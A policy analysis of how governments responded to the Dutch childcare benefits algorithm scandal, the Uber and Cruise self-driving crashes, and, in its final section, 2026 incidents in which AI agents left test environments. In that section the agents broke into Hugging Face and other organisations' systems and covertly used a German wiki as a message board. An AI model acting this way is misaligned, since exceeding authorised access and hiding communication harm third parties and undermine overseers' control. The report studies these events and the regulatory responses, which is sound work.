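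Group suspicion explains why many innocent parents were investigated, but it can't explain the cases from before 2013 or those of parents the office checked individually.

### What the risk model did

Each month between 2013 and the end of 2019, the risk model checked draft decisions on childcare and rent benefits before the office paid out. Analysts had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new claim or change with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and distance from home to the childcare centre, and produced a score from 0 to 1. Employees then reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but could not see why the model had picked them. They usually asked the parent for documents, and the payment could stop during the review.

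One indicator in the model recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model counted dual nationals as Dutch, contrary to the common claim that it penalised them, although the benefits office did unlawfully keep records of their second nationality. Being foreign was never enough on its own to produce a high score. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

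The official *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* has the fullest figures. From 2014 to 2019, staff reviewed about 26,000 childcare claims and 66,000 rent claims that the model had selected. Of the selected childcare applicants, 21% were not Dutch, compared with 4% of all recipients. Their average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485 overall, and only 23% had a partner, compared with 86% overall. Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. But the model also used the age of a person's citizen number to estimate how long they had been in the country, so it could single out migrants by that as well as by nationality.

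The model selected claims for review, and staff applying very harsh rules then decided whether someone was entitled to benefit or had committed fraud. There is no sign that they treated the model's selections more harshly than other claims they checked. Its direct reach was also limited. Even if each of the 26,000 childcare reviews had concerned a different victim, they would cover about 60% of the parents the state has since recognised as victims. The real share is surely much lower, because some people were reviewed more than once and many reviews must have ended without harm.

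The model's scores could also reach the anti-fraud teams indirectly, through staff who saw them while screening tips about abuse. Nobody has established how many investigations began or continued because of a score. On this evidence, the scandal is a weaker example of an algorithmic disaster than its reputation suggests, because the model only helped determine who was harmed, while the severity of the harm depended on the repayment rule.

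### Victims, money and delay

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim gets at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. A separate scheme pays up to €10,000 to each child of a victim, and had paid more than 115,000 children by then.

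Redress had cost about €6.9 billion by then, out of €11.3 billion budgeted. Only €1.7 billion of this was the basic compensation to parents. The rest covered costs such as debts, further damages, payments to relatives and running the operation, which employed nearly 1,900 full-time staff.

The operation has been so slow that courts have set the redress office 17,937 deadlines, of which it missed 14,083, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive. Parents who want more than the basic award must still prove or negotiate their further losses, and more than 20,000 had applied to do so by June. The ministry aims to finish by the end of 2027. It says the committee that assesses actual losses would have needed at least another ten to twenty years without the ministry's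 new settlement routes.

Whether the state has compensated the right people is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received money wrongly. The redress office could recognise someone as a victim partly because it had no proof that the tax authority had asked for missing documents before stopping the benefit. In these assessments, the office had not used a database of letters sent and received, which government auditors have since found reliable.

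In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, rejected the newspaper's account. She wrote that the database records that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied, so it can't be used to determine who was wronged. She refused to reopen the assessments because this would be hard to carry out and would throw families back into uncertainty. The decision is humane, but it means nobody will ever know the true number of victims.

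### Fines for the finance minister

In 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of privacy law: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in fraud investigations. It judged the last two discriminatory as well as unlawful. Computable reported that the authority had planned to announce a sanction that autumn but lacked the staff. It imposed a €2.75 million fine in November 2021, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

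The fine was as large as it was partly because the tax authority had misled the regulator. In July 2017 the authority's head said that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. In 2022 the regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered at least 244,000 people.

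The state both paid and received the two fines. They added no new rules, but they officially established that the model's use of nationality was illegal. Since then, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints about the benefits office. It found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27 and direct discrimination in one. These cases cover only people who chose to complain, so the proportion is weak evidence about victims in general.

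### From parents to all three branches of government

Officials first blamed the parents. As in Australia, the public readily accepted this because it had recently heard so much about benefit fraud. Some civil servants knew the blame was misplaced. In 2017 Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice. Seven years later, she became the minister responsible for redress.

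Persistent press reporting and questions from Omtzigt and another member of parliament, Renske Leijten, shifted the blame to the tax authority. In 2019 an official advisory committee found that the authority had shown institutional bias against parents. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible, resigned that December. The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in 2020, but they decided against a criminal investigation, and no official has been convicted.

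In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which held ministers and officials responsible. It also criticised parliament for passing the law and the courts for upholding its harsh application. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned four weeks later. The political damage was temporary, because Rutte's party won the most seats in the March 2021 election and he returned in January 2022 at the head of the same four-party coalition.

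The second inquiry had stronger powers and heard witnesses under oath in 40 public hearings. Its report concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens". It attributed this to budget cuts, financial incentives to find fraud, careless data sharing and laws that treated mistakes as fraud, and it warned that these patterns remained. The outgoing cabinet left the full reply to its successor, which sent one in December 2024, more than nine months after the report, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid en Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024).

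Spreading the blame this widely is the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, and probably more accurate. But when a report blames everyone, no single body has to act on it. Only a few of the many recommendations concerned data and algorithms.

### Dutch oversight of algorithms

The strongest Dutch decision on a government algorithm came from a court, before the cabinet fell. A system called SyRI combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud, and the government used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society groups sued in 2018. On February 5, 2020, the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment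 was binding, but it covered only one system and set up no ongoing supervision. Parliament has since passed another law on sharing data between agencies to fight crime and fraud, which critics call "Super SyRI". It took effect in 2025.

In December 2021, Rutte's new coalition promised that the law would require checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and that a watchdog would oversee this. The measures that followed were weaker than the coalition had promised.

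A public algorithm register opened in December 2022. Government bodies use it to describe the algorithms they run, including each one's purpose and the data it uses. No law requires them to take part, although ministers have pressed departments to list their riskier systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register.

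The watchdog became a coordination unit inside the data protection authority. The unit started work in January 2023 with a budget of €1 million. It reports on risks from algorithms across the economy and helps other regulators agree on how to apply the rules. It got no new power to inspect or fine, and when the authority acts against an algorithm, it relies on privacy law that predates the unit.

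The regulator has used that law a good deal. In July 2025 it found that another of the tax authority's databases had processed data in a discriminatory way. It then pressed the tax authority to plan tests of all its tools for selecting people, and received the plan on time, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirms. In March 2026, six years after the first findings, the tax authority remained under intensified supervision, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

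Human rights impact assessments are the third measure. In July 2021 the interior ministry published a method developed at Utrecht University. Officials use it to examine why they want an algorithm, what data it needs, how staff will use its output and which rights it could infringe. The lower house passed a motion in 2022 asking the government to make such assessments compulsory. Motions don't bind the government, and no general Dutch law has followed. The benefits office said it would use the method, according to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

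Practice shows signs of improvement. Dienst Toeslagen (2025) describes a newer model for choosing which rent benefit claims to check. It uses just two criteria: whether the applicant owns the supposedly rented home, and whether a partner at the same address is missing from the claim. Both bear directly on entitlement, and the office tested them on random samples, a safeguard the old model lacked.

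### The benefits law

Parliament changed the repayment rule faster, and with binding law. In July 2020 it added a hardship clause to the benefits act and let the office reduce unreasonable repayment demands. Since January 2021 the act has also required the office to weigh the consequences of its decisions and avoid disproportionate ones. Under these changes, a parent who cannot prove €500 of costs should no longer lose €10,000.

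The design of the benefits system has not changed. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) acknowledges that more than six million households depend on benefits that are still paid as advances. A family whose income rises can therefore still owe money a year later. The second inquiry urged parliament to abolish the system. Successive governments have agreed in principle and planned to pay childcare centres directly, but they have postponed that reform to 2029. It would remove most of the risk for parents at once, but it would cost a great deal, and childcare centres are already short of staff.

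### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before a public body first uses one, it must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The body must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong, and then notify the regulator.

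These duties fit the Dutch risk model closely. The act keeps some systems out of the high-risk class if they only prepare work for a human, but not if they profile people. This exception would have been an obvious defence for the benefits office, except that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens classed the risk model as profiling.

The Dutch scandal may have strengthened the case for the act's high-risk category for benefits, but it can't have been the origin. Campaigners and politicians often present the category and these other parts of the act as a response to the scandal. However, the European Commission had already named social security as a public service that might count as high-risk when it published its white paper on AI in February 2020, five months before the regulator reported on the Dutch model. The Commission's draft law of April 2021 contained the benefits category in nearly its final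 form, and officials had been preparing the draft since well before the cabinet fell.

The claim is more plausible for the impact assessment. The Commission's draft did not include one, and the European Parliament added it in 2023. Members of the parliament had put a formal question to the Commission about the Dutch scandal and algorithms in June 2022, while negotiating the act, and the Dutch assessment method was available as a model. Legislators therefore knew about the case and used it as an argument, but they might have added the duty without it, since academics and rights groups across Europe were asking for the same thing.

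The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted earlier that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the systems before then. A benefits office could therefore run an old model for almost ten years after the Dutch cabinet resigned without meeting these duties, although privacy and equality law would still apply.

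### The student grant checks

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, was accusing students with a migration background of fraud far more often than others. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO had used a formula since 2012 to decide whose address to investigate. The formula gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Investigators then visited some of them at home.

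The formula used no data on nationality or ethnicity, but students with a migration background scored higher because they are more likely to attend vocational colleges and live near their families. An outside review confirmed the bias in March 2024, and the education minister apologised. In November 2024 the data protection authority ruled the formula discriminatory and unlawful, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

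DUO kept using the formula for more than two years after the cabinet fell over the treatment of benefit claimants. Neither the register nor the coordination unit, then six months old, exposed the problem. The case also shows why removing a nationality indicator is a weak remedy, since ordinary facts about education and address can have much the same effect.

### The four tests

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
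|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship clause and proportionate repayment | Yes, in 2020 and 2021 | Good | Childcare, rent, health and child benefits | Yes |
| Algorithm register | No; voluntary | Partial | Government bodies that take part | None |
| Algorithm coordination unit | No; a new body without new powers | Partial | All sectors | Too early to judge |
| Human rights impact assessments | No; voluntary in Dutch law | Good for the risk model | Government bodies that choose to use them | None |
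| EU AI Act on public benefits | Only partly because of the scandal | Good for the risk model; none for repayment | AI systems across the EU | Not yet in force; delayed to December 2027 |

Only the change to benefits law passes all four tests, and it does not address algorithms. Unlike the other measures, it had to fix a single faulty rule, which the Council of State had already abandoned and parliament could replace without waiting for standards or creating a regulator.

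The AI Act applies in every member state and would have covered the self-learning childcare model. But its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. DUO's formula was a short list of such rules, so an agency could probably introduce the same formula in 2028 without carrying out the new assessment.

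## Self-driving car accidents: a driver convicted, a company closed and reporting duties

In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only the driver whom Uber employed to watch over the car. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California stopped Cruise's driverless cars about three weeks later, and GM gave up on robotaxis (taxis without drivers) in 2024. Neither accident clearly led to a binding rule about its cause, and the rules that made it possible to punish Cruise existed before the accident.

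### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber was testing its own driving software in modified Volvo SUVs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This account follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Even with the limits Uber had set on its braking, the car could have stopped in about 135 feet.

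The software classified each object it detected and then predicted where the object would go. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving, or along the next lane |
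| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used an object's past positions to predict its path. But each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

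With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no warning during that second.

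When the delay ended, the car could not avoid Herzberg, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard when that would only soften a collision. The car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. By the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had changed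 its radar frequency and both systems worked together.

### The driver and the company

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

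The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had made such inattention likely. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. Uber then had the driver do both people's jobs, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. They knew drivers used their phones, because they had caught 18 doing so in the year before the crash. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan.

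Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the case so that the local office could consider other charges, and in 2020 it charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

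This case comes closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than any other here, although Vasquez had broken a clear rule against using a phone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to react instantly. Vasquez would have had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds, so it is more useful to ask whether people can stay alert while watching a machine that nearly always drives well. Uber's design depended on a human monitor, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that humans are "notoriously poor monitors".

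Polk's decision is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because a company can have a poor safety culture without committing a crime. But the criminal case ended more than five years after the crash and did not change how other companies tested their cars.

### What regulators did about Uber

Uber had moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a permit. Arizona required no permit for cars with a driver inside. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB found in November 2019 that the state had changed nothing else, so any other company could still test as Uber had. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and have experts review the application. Arizona put some conditions for driverless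 cars into law in 2021 but did not add the expert review.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded more directly. Its transport department published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Under the voluntary guidance, companies testing above 25 mph were expected to have a second person in the car or give a single driver extra training. All six companies testing in the state complied. A 2022 state law made approval compulsory but also allowed cars with nobody inside.

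The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA already invited such assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March but did not go on to make the assessments compulsory.

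### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car with nobody inside. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

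The human driver caused the initial collision, but early news reports blamed Cruise's car, and the company's managers were preoccupied with correcting them. They showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. None of those who briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) mentioned it. They said they had meant to play the full video rather than describe the dragging.

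The two sides disagree about what the DMV saw. The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. The firm worked for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators and could not establish conclusively which video the DMV had seen. Cruise could have told the DMV about the dragging in one sentence, whether or not the video played in full.

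The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, eleven days after it received the full footage. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency said Cruise's silence had made it harder to judge the cars' safety.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". It had investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators, not whether the cars were safe, so it was bound to stress Cruise's silence. The accident alone could have justified a suspension, since the car drove off with a person trapped beneath it. But the DMV might well have accepted a quick software fix from a company it trusted. Newsday reported that Cruise made such a fix the next month, when it recalled all 950 of its cars.

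### Small fines and a large loss

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days of the suspension, as Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported. Its chief executive resigned that November. The fines that followed were small:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, settled for $112,500. Fortune (2024) had reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million, and that Cruise had offered $75,000.
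- NHTSA collected $1.5 million in September 2024 under a consent order. The NHTSA order also records that Cruise had to add missing details to four earlier crash reports. Cruise had to submit a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter for at least two years, according to the American Association for Justice.
- Federal prosecutors collected $500,000 in November 2024. They charged Cruise with filing a false report but agreed to hold off prosecution for three years if it met their terms.

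These come to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It then merged Cruise's technical staff into its work on driver assistance. The accident was therefore not the only reason Cruise closed, but a company losing money every month can't easily survive a long suspension while a rival carries passengers.

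According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the accident. It had given the agency the full video on the first day. Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of intending to impede or influence the investigation, although its own lawyers had found in January that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead.

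Prosecutors charged Cruise after its car injured someone in 2023 whom another driver had already hit, but did not charge Uber after its car killed someone in 2018. This is partly because a federal duty to report such crashes existed by 2023 but not in 2018.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA created that duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order. As the National Law Review's *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA* (2024) explains, manufacturers and operators have to report crashes by deadlines that depend on the severity of the crash. At first, they had to report the worst crashes within one day and send an update after ten, and report minor crashes of automated cars monthly. The order also covers crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

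Herzberg's death probably did not produce the order, which came more than three years later, under a new administration, when crashes involving driver assistance were getting much of the attention. The order also did not adopt the NTSB's proposal that officials check a company's precautions before testing, and instead required companies to report crashes afterwards.

In June 2025 NHTSA loosened the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only notable consequence was a towed vehicle, or automated cars' minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Some of this is sensible, since reports written within a day are often wrong and regulators learn little from scraped bumpers. But NHTSA may now learn of a dangerous fault four days later than before, while the rest of the fleet is still driving.

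NHTSA issued the order under its power to demand information rather than through the slow process of writing a regulation, so the agency could both adopt and weaken it quickly.

### California's permits

California has regulated the testing of automated cars since 2014. In April 2018 it added permits for testing without a driver and for offering rides to the public, under rules it had prepared before Herzberg's death. Companies must test under controlled conditions first, train their drivers and report crashes. Under the same rules, the DMV can suspend a permit at once if it sees an unreasonable risk (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so it needed no new law to stop Cruise.

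The suspension did not affect Waymo, Cruise's rival in San Francisco, KQED reported. City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension but also wanted limits on robotaxis generally. In the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), he again asked the Public Utilities Commission to reverse its August 2023 decision to let robotaxis expand without limit. The commission did not, and in 2024 it allowed Waymo to expand further.

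New rules came slowly. A state law passed in 2024 took effect in July 2026. It lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, which they could not do before because tickets go to drivers. It also requires companies to keep an emergency phone line and move their cars away from an area when emergency services ask. Lawmakers were responding at least as much to robotaxis that had blocked fire engines as to the dragging. The DMV's proposal of April 2025 more directly addressed the problem Cruise had exposed, calling for more detailed reporting and milder sanctions than a full suspension, such as limits on fleet size.

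### Congress

Congress had come close to passing a national law on self-driving cars before Herzberg died. In September 2017 the House passed, without opposition, a bill that would have let companies put many more cars without standard controls on the road. It would also have made safety assessments compulsory, as the NTSB later recommended. Some senators already objected to the Senate's version, and the crash strengthened their opposition. The bill lapsed at the end of 2018. The crash therefore helped block a law that would have relaxed some rules but also created the federal check missing in Tempe.

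In February 2026, a House subcommittee approved a similar bill. It would let a manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 cars a year from federal standards, instead of 2,500. In exchange, companies would have to set out the evidence that their cars are safe. The bill's supporters want to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, so if it passes, the two accidents will have had little to do with it.

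### Whether stopping one company is enough

There is a good argument for dealing with a young technology case by case, because regulators don't yet know which designs will work and a rule based on one failure can soon become useless. Requiring two people in every test car would have made sense as a response to the Tempe crash, but not for cars designed to run empty. The NTSB accepted that it would be difficult to write a standard test of how well a car perceives its surroundings.

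Badly chosen rules can add risk. California required companies to report how often their software handed control back to a driver. Critics whom the NTSB cites pointed out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand back control. A suspension avoids this problem because it responds to what a particular car did, and it doesn't restrict more careful competitors.

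But a suspension comes after someone has been hurt, and other companies learn little from it unless the regulator explains what they should do. The DMV described the fault in a few sentences of its order. It said publicly that Cruise had to take certain steps to get its permits back but did not list them. Waymo had no new duty to show that its cars would detect a person trapped underneath.

Case-by-case enforcement also needs general rules. The DMV could stop Cruise because every company needed a permit, and prosecutors could charge it because every company had to report crashes. Arizona could stop Uber, but it had no standing process for checking the next company. Enforcement can therefore replace detailed technical standards for a while, but not permits and reporting duties. It also depends on regulators finding out what happened, and in San Francisco they had to learn it from another agency.

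### The four tests

The suspensions and fines applied existing powers to one company, so they do not count as rules.

| Measure | Adoption | Fit | Reach | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of test plans in Arizona | No | Would have been good | None | None |
| Pennsylvania's testing guidance | No; voluntary until a 2022 law | Good for Uber | Companies testing in the state | Too early to judge the law |
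| Compulsory federal safety assessments | No | Would have been partial | None | None |
| Federal crash-reporting order | Doubtful | Poor for Uber; good for Cruise's silence | Automated driving and driver assistance nationwide | Yes, but loosened in 2025 |
| California's permits | No; older than both accidents | Good for Cruise | All companies testing or operating in the state | Yes |
| California's law on driverless cars' violations | Partly because of Cruise | Poor | All driverless cars in the state | Too early to judge |

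The record is weakest on the adoption of new rules, even though both accidents received worldwide coverage. One reason may be that each had an obvious culprit whom the authorities could deal with under existing law. Once Vasquez faced charges and Cruise's cars were off the road, officials had less need to show they were acting. No rule adopted because of either accident requires a test car to keep its factory-fitted automatic braking switched on, or a driverless car to check that nobody is underneath before it moves.

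## The 2026 escapes of AI agents: a first test on advanced AI

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had also left test environments. No one died or lost a home. By early December, neither Congress nor the European Union had adopted a binding rule in response to the escapes, though the EU was preparing to use an existing law.

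### What the companies disclosed

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

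Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". The agents ran on several models, including a research prototype the company never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards used in its public products.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Meta disclosed something similar in the following weeks.

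The first accounts understated the Hugging Face breach. An outside review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, instead of one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

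In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had also used more than ten other websites, but did not classify this activity as hacking.

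By Birkland's definition, the July breach was a fairly weak focusing event. Politicians and the public learned of it at the same moment, but the harm was slight and the main victim was a technology company that did not want to punish anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked for openness about the details and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The escapes left no group comparable to the relatives of those killed in the MAX crashes, who pressed Congress and the courts for years.

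### American measures from before July

Two American measures from June 2026 were not responses to the escapes, though they are easy to mistake for that. The first, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. It set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release. Participation is voluntary, as Newsday reported.

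The other measure was compulsory. In mid-June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

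This episode is some evidence against the view that governments act on AI only after visible harm, because the Commerce Department acted within days on a report about what a model might help someone do. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the order and interventions like this one amount to licensing in practice. If so, the system has few published rules and applies when a company wants to release a model. It would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which broke into Hugging Face without ever coming up for release.

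### Three bills and a hearing

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. A company without a working switch could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

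*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill names the Hugging Face breach as an example, although its draft is dated July 13, three days before anyone had announced the breach. Kingdon's account predicts this order of events.

The bill also fits the event less well than its timing suggests. Developers would have to report only certain events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once they left the test environment, but the bill's drafters evidently did not have this situation in mind.

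A shutdown switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. Anthropic did not discover its April incidents until late July, and OpenAI missed the early signs of its own, so neither company would have had a reason to shut anything down before the damage was done.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

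On September 30, Republican senator Josh Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing on rogue agents. He had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not attend. Hawley wanted the law to treat an agent as a product. If a company built one recklessly and it shut down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to stay ahead of China, while Democrats wanted compulsory safety standards.

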